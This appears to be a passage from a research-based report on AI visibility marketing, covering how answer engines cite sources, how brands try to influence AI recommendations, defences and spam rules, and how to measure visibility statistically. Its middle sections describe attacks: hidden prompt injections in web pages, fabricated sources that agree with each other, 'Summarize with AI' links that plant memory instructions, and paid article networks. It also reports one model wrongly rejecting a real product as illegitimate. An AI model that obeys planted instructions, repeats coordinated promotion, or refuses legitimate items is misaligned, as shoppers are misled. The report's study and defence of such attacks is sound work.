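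| Engines | Prompts compared | Jaccard similarity, pages | Jaccard similarity, websites | Prompts with no page in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 12 | 0.0029 | 0.0176 | 91.7% |
| ChatGPT and Google | 11 | 0.0000 | 0.0154 | 100.0% |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | 13 | 0.0055 | 0.0167 | 84.6% |
| Copilot and Google | 11 | 0.0120 | 0.0260 | 81.8% |
| Copilot and Perplexity | 14 | 0.0102 | 0.0393 | 85.7% |
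| Google and Perplexity | 12 | 0.0165 | 0.0418 | 66.7% |

The average similarity was 0.0079. If each list had ten pages, that would mean roughly one shared page in every seven comparisons. On the ten prompts that all four engines answered, no two engines had a page in common among their first five citations. The average similarity on those prompts was 0.0072. It would have been 0.127 if each engine had drawn as many pages as it actually cited at random from everything the four cited for a prompt, so differences in list length don't explain the low similarity.

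These numbers are startling, but they come from a narrow test. All 15 prompts asked about AI visibility software, a field whose sellers publish many comparison pages, so engines may have had dozens of nearly interchangeable sources to choose from. Overlap for luggage or banking could well be higher. Tannenbaum also matched exact web addresses, so a tracking tag at the end of an address could make one page look like two. Comparing whole websites avoids that problem and still gives an overlap of only 0.0265. He has not released the full log of citations. He also founded Aiso Boost, which sells AI visibility software and benefits from a finding that no engine can stand in for another, a conflict of interest he declares.

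Engines can give the same names while citing different sources. *Ask Again* (2026) compares the lists of items that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave in answer to the same prompts. Lists from different engines had similarity scores of 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for repeated answers from one engine. These scores come from other prompts and describe the answers, not their sources, so they can't be compared directly with Tannenbaum's. But they suggest that a brand well known across the web may appear on several engines even though each engine cites different pages about it. If so, managing a separate presence on every engine, as Cadwallader recommends, may matter less than the source figures imply.

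### Searches the user never sees

Much of the low overlap could arise even if search ranking alone determined which sources AI answers cite, so it doesn't necessarily count against the SEO view. The studies compare an AI answer's sources with the results for the words the user typed, but the engine may have searched for something else.

Google calls turning one question into several queries "query fan-out". Suppose an engine does this with the shopper's question about carry-on suitcases, sending three queries and keeping the top three pages from each, for nine pages in total. If only two of them also appear in the top ten results for the shopper's original sentence, a researcher will record an overlap of 22 percent, even though ordinary ranking chose all nine.

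How common hidden searches are depends on the question. Tannenbaum's *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) examined 80 prompts that real people had given ChatGPT on legal, technology, travel and beauty subjects. It found hidden searches behind 18 of the 23 commercial prompts (78.3 percent), but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The 20 prompts that triggered searches produced 42 queries, an average of 2.1 each. The sample is small, but the gap between commercial and informational prompts is too wide to be an accident of sampling. The visible results are the poorest guide to what the engine searched for on shopping questions, which matter most to Profound's customers.

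The index may differ too. A page can rank well on Bing and badly on Google, so an engine that relies on Bing will cite pages missing from Google's results even if it follows Bing's ranking faithfully. Google doesn't always use its full ranking either. PPC Land cites antitrust court documents that describe FastSearch, a Google technology that retrieves fewer documents than ordinary search and returns them sooner, at lower quality. Even one company's system can produce very different source lists. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports a Jaccard similarity of just 0.034 between the websites in Google's Chinese-language and English-language overviews. That difference doesn't mean Chinese websites need a new profession in place of SEO.

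None of this proves the SEO view, because engines that ignored rank could produce the same low overlap. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to record the hidden queries, run them on the engine's own index, and check whether the cited pages ranked higher than the uncited ones. Tannenbaum couldn't do this in his four-engine study because he observed only the citations that users see.

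His second paper contains a partial test of relevance. For each of 199 prompts, he scored how closely the wording of the best-matching page on one company's website fitted the prompt. He then measured how well the scores predicted which prompts led an engine to cite the site, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, so a page that closely matched the prompt had a modest advantage on Gemini and hardly any on GPT. But he compared pages with the user's wording instead of the hidden queries, and he collected the pages more than two months after the answers. The test also didn't measure links or reputation, which SEO works on too.

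### What remains in dispute

Profound's chief executive, Cadwallader, agrees with the sceptics that SEO still matters. "There's this idea that SEO is dead, and I very much disagree," he told Lazarus, though he called what Profound does "way bigger". He expects SEO specialists to become "marketing engineers" who combine analytics, automation and AI systems. Google and Cadwallader therefore agree that a company with an unreadable, badly ranked website should fix that first.

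Other sellers agree. Kumar (2026) writes in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* that GEO "is built on top of good SEO" because AI engines mostly take in what companies already publish for search. Kumar, the paper's only author, lists the AI visibility firm Ranqo as his affiliation and studies data from its platform, so the paper's references to Ranqo's earlier studies are a company citing itself. His concession about SEO is more believable because he has a new service to sell, although something "built on top of" SEO can still be sold as a separate service.

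Kumar's main result doesn't settle how much of a brand's visibility in AI answers ordinary search optimization can explain. In more than 100,000 answers collected between March and May 2026, household names appeared in 73 percent of relevant answers on their first day of tracking, mid-sized brands in 44 percent, and small ones in 11 percent. Famous companies tend to have well-linked websites, which would favour the SEO explanation. But they also appear often in the text that models learn from, and work on search rankings can't change that.

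SEO and work on AI visibility differ most clearly in that one aims to get a page cited and the other to get a brand mentioned. Tannenbaum's second paper also covers 34,960 results from GPT and Gemini for prompts that didn't name the brand in question. When neither the brand's name nor its website turned up in the searches and sources he could observe, GPT mentioned the brand in 2.8 percent of answers and Gemini in 3.8 percent. When the engine cited the brand's own website without having searched for the brand by name, the figures were 49.0 percent for GPT and 58.4 percent for Gemini. A brand is therefore far more likely to be mentioned when its page is retrieved, which is the traditional aim of SEO. The cause could partly run the other way, since an engine that is going to recommend a brand may cite its website for that reason.

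But GPT still left out the brand in about half of the answers that cited its website. This happened to Tessary when the engine used its size guide but recommended Halden. A conventional SEO report would have shown a success, because the page ranked well enough for the engine to use it. Tessary would need a different measurement to find out that the answer never named it. It may also need to improve the magazine's opinion of its suitcases, more than its own search rank, to change the answer.

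Whether that extra work deserves its own name, team and budget is partly a question of how companies organize marketing. Google already gives site owners free reports on how often its AI features link to them, but these cover only Google and don't count mentions without links. The factual dispute is about why companies like the one in Lightspeed's example are prominent in ordinary search but nearly absent from AI answers. If such a company is missing because it ranks badly for the hidden queries, its existing SEO team could close much of the gap once it had the list of queries. If the company ranks well for them and engines still name its competitors, the team would need to learn something it can't find out from search rankings.

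## The case that selling visibility makes AI answers less trustworthy

Some critics object to the work of getting brands into AI answers. They argue that people take an AI answer as impartial advice and can't see that brands pay to shape the pages it draws on. They conclude that answers will, over time, favour the companies that spend the most, even when a competitor's product is better.

Nobody disputes that brands pay Profound, since that is how it earns its income. The evidence for the rest of the argument is much stronger on some points than on others.

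### What a reader can tell from an answer

AI answers often sound like advice from a knowledgeable friend. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79 percent of its responses, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product "best" in 73 percent of its responses, while the other two did so in fewer than half of theirs. When a question was repeated, the same system called a product the best in one answer but not in another in 27 to 40 percent of cases. A shopper who asks only once can't tell whether a second answer would have sounded less certain.

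The audit measured how the systems write, not what people believe. *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a report by Microsoft security researchers, argues that people don't always check an assistant's recommendation as carefully as they would an unfamiliar website. That is plausible, but the report offers no survey or experiment to support it.

The claim that readers can't see the payment is easier to defend. Suppose Tessary, the invented luggage maker, pays a website for a favourable article, and the website labels it "sponsored". A model can repeat the article's claims without the label. The shopper would have to open the link to see the label, and the answer may not link to the article. Much of what brands buy, such as a consultant's help in rewriting a size guide, carries no label. People have always read company websites written to sell them something, but they could see whose website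 they were reading.

### Experiments on product recommendations

*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), by Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju, showed that a seller could change a model's recommendations by adding a specially designed string of text to a product's information page. In their test, a product that had been missing from the model's list became its top recommendation. They shuffled the products in each trial so the result didn't depend on a lucky position. But the catalogue was fictitious, and they didn't test a commercial answer engine.

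Two other teams did, and Martinez summarizes their results. Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) hid instructions in a web page and raised their target by about three places in recommendations from a Perplexity model. They gave the model the web addresses, so the experiment didn't test whether the engine would have found the page. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) worked with Bing, Perplexity and plugins, which let a model use other software. In one test, their changes raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0 to 59.4 percent. They also made models up to 7.2 times as likely to choose some plugins. The companies have since changed these products.

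*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that compared several kinds of manipulation on newer models. The researchers gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models received real search results, but the researchers had replaced one to three of the top results with fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended that product or service.

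| Fabricated material | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search-result summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One source that looks authoritative | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several seemingly independent sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authoritative-looking source that other sources cite | 37.2% | 75.0% |

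Hidden commands mostly failed to influence the models, but false agreement between sources worked on many of them. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model overall, copying a single source made little difference, but adding different sources that agreed raised the attack's success rate from 39 percent with one source to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Agreement between independent sources is normally good evidence, so this weakness is hard to remove, and anyone who can publish the same claim under several names can exploit it.

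Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31.4 percent of attacks. In 15 percent of the failed attacks that used sources citing one another, the answer did not endorse the product but still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

These percentages are for fabricated pages that have already reached the top of the search results. On the open web, a manipulator would first have to get them there, which is the difficult part, and search engines work to prevent it.

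### Hidden instructions and paid articles on the live web

Hidden instructions exist on the live web, but they are rare and seldom work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases that try to override a model's instructions and found them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two further databases brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Roughly 1,500 of these aimed to manipulate somebody's reputation, while many of the rest tried to protect a site's content or identify AI visitors. In tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 percent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was about 1 percent or less when models also received the page's structure. The count of instructions is a minimum, because a search for known phrases will miss subtler wording.

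Microsoft found that companies also try to influence AI assistants through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may affect answers weeks later. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Microsoft gives no success rate and reports that some of the behaviour no longer works in its Copilot assistant.

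Paid articles are a much bigger business, at least in China. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a paid service getting major AI assistants to recommend a nonexistent product within days. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) then studied how one such operation works. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, identified the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. They counted an account as part of the network if its posts showed signs of coordination, such as titles that also appeared on other accounts.

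The search led to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms. The 1,985 that the team analysed had published an estimated 466,357 paid articles, mostly for ordinary goods and services. Many accounts had names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers. Articles with so few human readers only make commercial sense if search engines and AI systems find them. The accounts came to favour ranked lists that answered a shopper's question and put the client first. These lists and similar buying guides made up 16 percent of paid articles from the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57 percent in 2025.

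In October 2026 the team asked nine Chinese and American answer engines the questions that these articles targeted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the cited pages that the team could retrieve. Adding apparent copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2 percent. Counting every page that named the client gave 20 percent, but that figure includes genuine coverage. The network's share was highest, at 18 percent, for Wenxin, the assistant run by the Chinese search company Baidu.

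In one campaign, at least 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming the client, a bicycle brand, and many of the articles ranked it as the "king" above four "queens". Wenxin repeated that ranking in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

The size of the network is uncertain because the team inferred most of its members using a rule. In a check of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 60 of the 65 that a human judged to be part of the network, but also 5 of the 7 judged to be ordinary.

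The ChatGPT results are also weak evidence about what its users see. ChatGPT cited no pages that the team could trace to the network's authors or to copies of their articles, but the team reached it through a developer interface running models from 2024. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that ChatGPT's ordinary and developer interfaces shared only 12 percent of the websites they displayed for identical questions.

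### Whether the biggest spender wins

Tang and colleagues also found that in 334 answers covering 14 of the network's clients, the engines named the client 52 percent of the time and the leading brand in the same category 68 percent. The clients' rate is high for lesser-known brands, but the study didn't compare them with similar brands that bought no articles, so it can't show how much of the 52 percent the articles caused.

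Clients with more articles were not mentioned more often. Across the 14 clients, the correlation between the number of articles and the rate of mentions was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. In a separate test of 40 clients, it was −0.002. The category mattered far more. Engines nearly always named the client in some categories, such as exam preparation, and hardly ever in others, such as cat food. These results are evidence against a simple link between spending and mentions, although the number of articles is only a rough measure of spending, since one article on a popular website may cost more than dozens on obscure accounts.

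Money may influence AI answers more through a brand's general fame than through services like Profound's. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that brands with more advertising, search interest, news coverage and online discussion tended to be more prominent in AI recommendations. Google search interest was the strongest predictor, followed by online conversation. Advertising can make people search for a brand, which would favour companies with large budgets, but people also search for products because friends recommend them. Well-known brands would have this advantage even if Profound didn't exist, and a small company with a good product might use answer engine optimization (AEO) to overcome it.

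So the critics' conclusion is too strong, even before considering that competitors' efforts may partly cancel out. The evidence better supports the narrower complaint that paid material reaches AI answers and readers have little chance of recognizing it. Such material can mislead a shopper whether or not the company behind it has the largest budget.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues added instructions to examine sources, compare them and look for signs of manipulation. The attack success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent on MiniMax M2.7. On Gemini and DeepSeek, attacks still succeeded at more than half their original rate.

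A skeptical model can also reject real products. The same team asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Without any manipulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as illegitimate in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini answered those questions well, but when the researchers planted sources for invented add-ons, it recommended installing them in all ten cases.

A page can be optimized for an answer engine without containing a false statement, so checking facts doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained a defence to detect the optimization itself. It works on the step that ranks pages before a model reads them. Each training example contains an original page, a version rewritten to attract citations, and another useful page on the same question. The ranker learns to rank both untouched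 pages above the rewritten one.

To do this, the team divides the probability that the retrained ranker gives each page by the probability that the original ranker gave it. The natural logarithm of that ratio measures how far the page has moved. If a rewritten page's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the result is ln 0.25, or about −1.4. Training makes this number lower for the rewritten page than for the untouched pages. It also penalizes the squared difference between the two untouched pages' numbers, so that the ranker doesn't promote one at the other's expense.

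The second part of the defence gives the answering model written advice on using sources, which the team refines by comparing successes with failures. In tests of seven rewriting methods on five models, the full system cut average attack success from 50.32 to 6.20 percent. The models still used untouched pages 94.12 percent as much as before.

Those results are good, but the ranker learns to spot rewritten text, whether or not it is dishonest. Li and colleagues define an attack by its malicious intent, which a ranker can't observe. If Tessary used the same methods to improve an honest page, the defence might demote it too. Martinez warns that strict filters could hurt small publishers that are only describing their products, and that loose ones favour anyone who can publish in bulk.

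Tang and colleagues suggest a defence that depends less on writing style. Answer engines could group pages from coordinated accounts, remove near-copies, and count each group as one source. This would address the false agreement that worked so well in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and it would be harder to evade than a filter for ranked lists. After the March broadcast drew attention to such lists, the network moved to other formats, and the share of its Bilibili articles with ranking titles fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026.

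### When influencing an answer helps its readers

Banning companies from influencing AI answers would leave many errors in place. Martinez reports that Xu and colleagues examined 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews and judged that about 11 percent had too little support in their sources. Unsupported claims may still be true, but some will be wrong, and the company an error concerns often has the strongest reason to find and correct it.

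Cadwallader's example of a neobank supports this case well, because AI models made false claims about its deposit insurance, and customers need to know whether their savings are protected. TBPN Digest notes that the solution involved marketing rather than retraining the models. The bank couldn't edit them, but it could work on the blog, Reddit posts and videos behind the false claims.

Each part of the remedy should be judged separately. Asking a blogger to correct a false statement leaves the decision to the blogger. A page on the bank's own website has an obvious author. A Reddit comment by an employee is honest only if the employee admits to working for the bank. The bank also has an interest in the wording, because many neobanks aren't insured themselves and place deposits with a partner bank that is. A correction that left this out would also be misleading.

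### Where optimization becomes manipulation

Martinez proposes that an edit meant to influence AI answers is acceptable only if it passes four tests. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Readers must be able to verify any statistics, reviews or references. The page must inform people and not give hidden commands to a model. The publisher must disclose its commercial interest and not invent faults in competitors' products.

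Correcting a false fact is easy to justify. When Tessary asks a retailer to correct the stated length of a product's warranty from two years to ten, shoppers get better information and the retailer can check the claim.

Adding true statistics usually passes, but a true number can still mislead. Suppose Tessary writes that 98 percent of its suitcases survived a drop test, but doesn't say that it tested only its most expensive model. Readers will think the figure covers all its suitcases. The statement passes if Tessary names the model and publishes enough about the test for others to check it.

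A "best products" list that ranks its own publisher first is the hardest case. If Tessary publishes "The ten best carry-ons of 2026" on its own website, explains its criteria, and describes Halden and Corvey fairly, a visitor can see who wrote the list and discount Tessary's first place accordingly. If Tessary pays for the same list to appear under the name of an invented travel magazine, it fails the disclosure test even if every measurement is correct. But the honest version can mislead too, because an answer engine may repeat the ranking without mentioning that the winner wrote it. Martinez's tests don't cover that omission because they apply only to the page.

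Hidden instructions bypass the shopper's judgement whatever they promote. A concealed command to recommend Tessary for its ten-year warranty would do so even though the warranty is real. The "Summarize with AI" buttons have the same problem. A careful user could find the extra instruction by inspecting the link, but the button's label gives no reason to look.

### Spam rules and advertising law

Google now includes attempts to manipulate AI responses in its definition of search spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google added this clarification on 15 May without creating new rules. Existing rules ban hidden text and mass-produced pages that add little value. Google can lower an offending site's rank or remove it from results.

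Another of Google's rules could apply to Tessary's letter to the magazine. Google treats sending someone a product in exchange for an article with a link as link spam, unless the link is tagged as sponsored or as one Google shouldn't follow. Offering a suitcase for an independent test, with no conditions, is different. The rule fits AI answers imperfectly, because a favourable paragraph can influence a model without a link. In that case, Google would have to rely on its broader ban on manipulating AI responses, which requires judging the paragraph's purpose.

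Google also prohibits automated searches without its permission, including those that check rankings. This affects the business of measuring brand visibility, since tools that track AI Overviews have to run many searches.

Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes Microsoft's original rule against hidden instructions, which threatens offending sites with demotion or removal. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft expanded the rule into a full section in early 2026 and extended its ban on keyword stuffing to cover artificial language designed to trigger citations. The same guidelines accept AEO as legitimate. A company may therefore make a page easier to cite, but not by filling it with unnatural wording, and plenty of commercial writing falls between the two.

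Advertising law can apply even where an answer engine's own rules don't. In the United States, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule forbids companies from passing off review sites they control as independent. European Union consumer law bans paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. Both could apply to Tessary's invented travel magazine, but they weren't written for AI answers. An answer may omit a label that satisfies the law on a web page.

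China has acted against the practice by name. Tang and colleagues explain that China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognizable, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to unlabelled promotion online. An unlabelled paid article is therefore covert advertising even if everything in it is true. After the March broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and one of its bulletins listed malicious marketing of this kind as a form of data poisoning. At about the time of that bulletin, in early September 2026, the bicycle brand's campaign largely replaced its rankings with other formats, including articles that called rankings and AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. The number of accounts in the network that published paid articles each month did not fall after the broadcast.

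## Whether a brand's visibility in AI answers can be measured

In November and December 2025, 600 volunteers ran the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, for a total of 2,961 runs. The prompts asked for recommendations on subjects ranging from chef's knives and headphones to cancer hospitals. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience-research firm, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells AI tracking, ran the study and published it in January 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, two runs of the same prompt gave the same list of brands less than 1 percent of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1 percent of the time.

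Visibility rates were much steadier than rankings. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands appeared in 60 to 90 percent of the answers on their subject, although their place in the list kept changing.

Each brand can appear in AI answers at a steady rate even if the full list of brands almost never repeats. Suppose ten brands each have a 70 percent chance of appearing in an answer, independently of one another. Two answers would both include or both omit a given brand 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but they would match on all ten brands only about 0.4 percent of the time (0.58¹⁰).

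Fishkin concluded that a visibility rate measured over many runs may be useful, but that any tool offering a "ranking position in AI" is "full of baloney". He had expected to find tracking pointless, which makes his partial approval more believable, though O'Donnell's company benefits from that approval. The volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so the study can't separate the engines' randomness from differences between users.

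Mike Sonders, founder of the tracking firm Contender, removed some of those differences in Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility*. He ran 12 prompts about business software 100 times each on the free version of ChatGPT, logged out and with a new IP address every time. A typical answer named about 10 brands, but the 100 answers to each prompt named 44 different brands between them, on average. Only about five of those 44 appeared in at least 80 percent of the answers.

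### How much repeated answers differ

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, tracked 32 German-language prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode for about 45 days in early 2026. The average Jaccard similarity between the sources cited on one day and those cited the next ranged from 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject. For brands mentioned in the answers, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.59.

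The team then repeated each prompt up to ten times in quick succession. The similarity between the answers' sources was 0.32 to 0.43, almost the same as from one day to the next, so most of the daily variation would have appeared even if nothing on the web had changed. The brands in the answers matched less closely in the quick repeats (0.33 to 0.48) than across days. A shorter gap shouldn't make answers differ more, so the two sets of answers probably differed in some other way.

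If two daily lists of sources are equally long, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 means that about half the sources change each day, not about 65 percent, as Schulte and colleagues interpret it. The index divides the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources across both lists, so each replacement counts twice, once for the source that left and once for the one that arrived. For equally long lists with similarity J, the share of sources that carries over is 2J/(1 + J), which is 52 percent when J is 0.35.

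In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent three engines 200 questions on each of three subjects (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) every day for nine days. He compared the websites cited in different answers to the same question. The typical similarity score was about 0.30 for Gemini, up to 0.40 for SearchGPT (OpenAI's search service) and 0.50 for Perplexity. These scores mean that about 46 percent of the websites cited in one Gemini answer also appeared in another, compared with up to about 57 percent for SearchGPT and about 67 percent for Perplexity.

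Sielinski also ran the running-gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours, too short a time for many web pages to change. Runner's World's share of Gemini's citations still varied between 5.3 and 7.7 percent.

Sielinski works for IQRush, an AI visibility company, and Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, which supplied his team's daily data. Companies that sell repeated checks benefit from a finding that one check is useless. But anyone can test this finding by asking an engine the same question ten times.

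### How many runs a visibility rate needs

A statistical calculation shows roughly how far a measured visibility rate may be from the true one. Each run scores 1 if the answer mentions the brand and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is p, the average score is p. The variance of a run's score, which is its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

When runs are independent, their variances add up, so the total score over n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

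√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95 percent of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. If a brand's true visibility rate is 30 percent, p(1 − p) is 0.21, and the margins are as follows:

| Runs | Standard error | 95 percent margin | Range of likely results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | ±28 points | 2% to 58% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | ±9 points | 21% to 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±3 points | 27% to 33% |

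Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The formula is only approximate for ten runs, but an exact calculation also shows wide variation. The brand would appear in one of the ten answers 12 percent of the time, and in five of them 10 percent of the time. Two marketers who each ran the prompt ten times could honestly report rates of 10 and 50 percent.

Schulte and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least seven times a day to measure brands and at least eight times to measure sources. They give a margin of about ±16 points for seven runs, which is too small because of how they calculated it. They drew random groups of seven from the same ten runs and measured how much the groups' rates varied. Any two of these groups share at least four runs, so they resemble each other more than two fresh sets of seven would. They acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound. Their standard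 error for a single run is 0.370, and dividing that by the square root of seven gives about 0.14, or a margin of ±27 points. Getting the standard error below their threshold of 0.10 would take 14 fresh runs.

Sonders recommends dozens of runs, or even more than 100, to get a precise figure for one prompt. Since few companies will pay for that, he suggests running the most important prompts about five times to tell whether a brand appears usually, sometimes or never. Even that is optimistic, because a brand that appears in 30 percent of answers would be missing from all five runs 17 percent of the time.

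Finding out which brands an engine names takes fewer runs than finding out how often it names them. In *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 50 buying questions to six AI models 15 times each, for 4,500 answers. Ten runs typically found 93 to 95 percent of the brands that all 15 runs together found. He warns that this is a percentage of the brands observed, and that nobody knows how many more would appear in a hundred runs. In an earlier paper, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), he noted that existing research gave no guidance on how many observations different purposes require. Żatuchin heads Rankfor.AI, another company that sells these audits.

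Profound runs each prompt once a day on each engine, more often than most tracking tools, which Sonders complains check a prompt only once per reporting period. But a week still yields only seven answers for one prompt on one engine. For a brand that truly appears in 30 percent of answers, that gives a margin of error of ±34 points, which narrows to ±16 points over a month. A customer therefore can't learn much from a weekly score for a single prompt, and Profound's figures become useful only when they combine many prompts.

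### Why related prompts make the error larger

Combining answers from many prompts reduces the margin of error less than the number of answers suggests. Tessary, the invented luggage maker, collected 24,000 answers in a month and had a visibility rate of 6 percent. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be ±0.3 percentage points. But they came from only 200 prompts, run 30 times on each of four engines, and answers to the same prompt tend to name the same brands, so the actual margin is wider.

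Suppose Tessary appears in half the answers to 24 of its prompts and in none of the answers to the other 176, for an overall rate of 6 percent. If the 200 prompts are a random sample of what shoppers might ask, a different sample could easily have included 15 or 33 prompts that turn up Tessary. The margin of error rises to ±2.3 points, more than seven times the simple estimate, and the 24,000 answers give about as much precision as 420 independent ones. Adding new prompts would narrow the margin, but running the same ones for another month would barely change it.

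Statisticians call this inflation of the variance the design effect. Sielinski (2026), in *From Stochastic to Stable*, measured it for citations, which also come in groups because one answer cites several sources. Across ten subjects and three engines, the average design effect ranged from 1.3 to 7.8. A value of 4 means the true margin of error is twice as wide as the one calculated by treating every citation as independent.

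In the same paper, Sielinski tested whether any standard number of queries would be enough to rank websites by their citations. He required the ranking to settle and the spread between websites' shares to exceed the typical measurement error. With up to 125 queries per subject, the ranking settled after 33 to 75 answers in all 30 combinations of subject and engine, but in three of them the spread never exceeded the error. Even after the last query, the margin of error for a typical top-ten website covered about five places. He concludes that no fixed number of queries suits every subject.

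A comparison between two companies includes the error in both measurements. In Sielinski's first paper, a sample of 200 running-gear queries gave Tom's Guide 9.5 percent of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World 6.0 percent. His margins of error for the two sites imply a margin of about 4 points for the gap between them, so the 3.5-point gap could be due to chance, although a marketer would probably call Tom's Guide the clear leader. When he repeated the queries 25 times over four hours, Tom's Guide was the most cited site, with a share of about 9.4 to 12.5 percent. Its lead seems to have been real, but one sample wasn't enough to establish it.

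### When a change between two weeks means something

A change between two weeks also includes the sampling error from both weeks. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 1.4 times either one when they are equal. With 100 independent runs each week and a rate near 30 percent, the margin for the difference is about ±13 points, so a rise from 30 to 40 percent could be chance. With 1,000 runs each week, the margin is ±4 points, and the same rise would be convincing.

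Tracking the same prompts in both weeks makes the comparison much more reliable, because an unusual choice of prompts affects both weeks equally and mostly cancels out. Tessary's rise from 6 to 9 percent in a month is far too large for the randomness of individual answers to explain, but it could still come from only a few prompts. If six of the 200 prompts went from never naming Tessary to always naming it, they would account for all three points. The marketing team should check how many prompts changed before concluding that the brand has become more prominent.

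The team is also likely to see false alarms. If it tests each of 200 prompts for a weekly change at the usual 95 percent confidence level, about ten will appear to have changed even when none has. A dashboard that highlights the week's biggest changes will mostly show these false alarms.

Some errors affect a whole day's answers. On the first day of Sielinski's test, National Geographic received 3.2 percent of Gemini's citations about bird feeders. He estimated the margin of error by resampling that day's answers and got a range of 2.4 to 4.2 percent. But the site's average over all nine days was 0.5 percent, because Gemini rarely cited it after the first day. Resampling one day's answers could not have shown that the day was unusual. An increase that lasts into a second or third week is better evidence than a larger one seen on a single day.

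A marketer who only compares each day's ranking with the previous day's can miss how far it moves over time. For the same subject, Sielinski found that the rankings of Gemini's sources on consecutive days had an average correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order, but the correlation between the first day and the last was 0.69.

### What a visibility score counts

Even with a small margin of error, it can be unclear what a visibility score measures. Martinez splits visibility into a vector, or ordered list, of seven quantities that range from an engine's search for pages to a purchase.

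| Quantity | What it measures | In the suitcase example |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverability | The chance that the engine retrieves a page | Tessary's size guide was among the candidates |
| Exposure | The page's rank and space in the material the model receives | The guide was one of four extracts |
| Mention or citation | The chance that the answer names the brand or links to the page | The answer cited Tessary but didn't mention it |
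| Prominence | Position, repetition and share of the text | Halden came first |
| Absorption | How much the source contributed to the answer | The forum thread may have helped Halden without getting a link |
| Fidelity | Whether the source supports the claims attached to it | Corvey's page did give the price of $179 |
| Outcome | Clicks, visits and sales | Unknown |

Profound's visibility score covers only mentions. Outsiders can't observe most of what happens before a mention, because engines don't publish the full set of pages they retrieve or the scores they give those pages. Measuring what happens after a mention, including whether anybody buys a suitcase, requires other data. Martinez accepts combining the seven into one score only if the weights reflect a stated goal.

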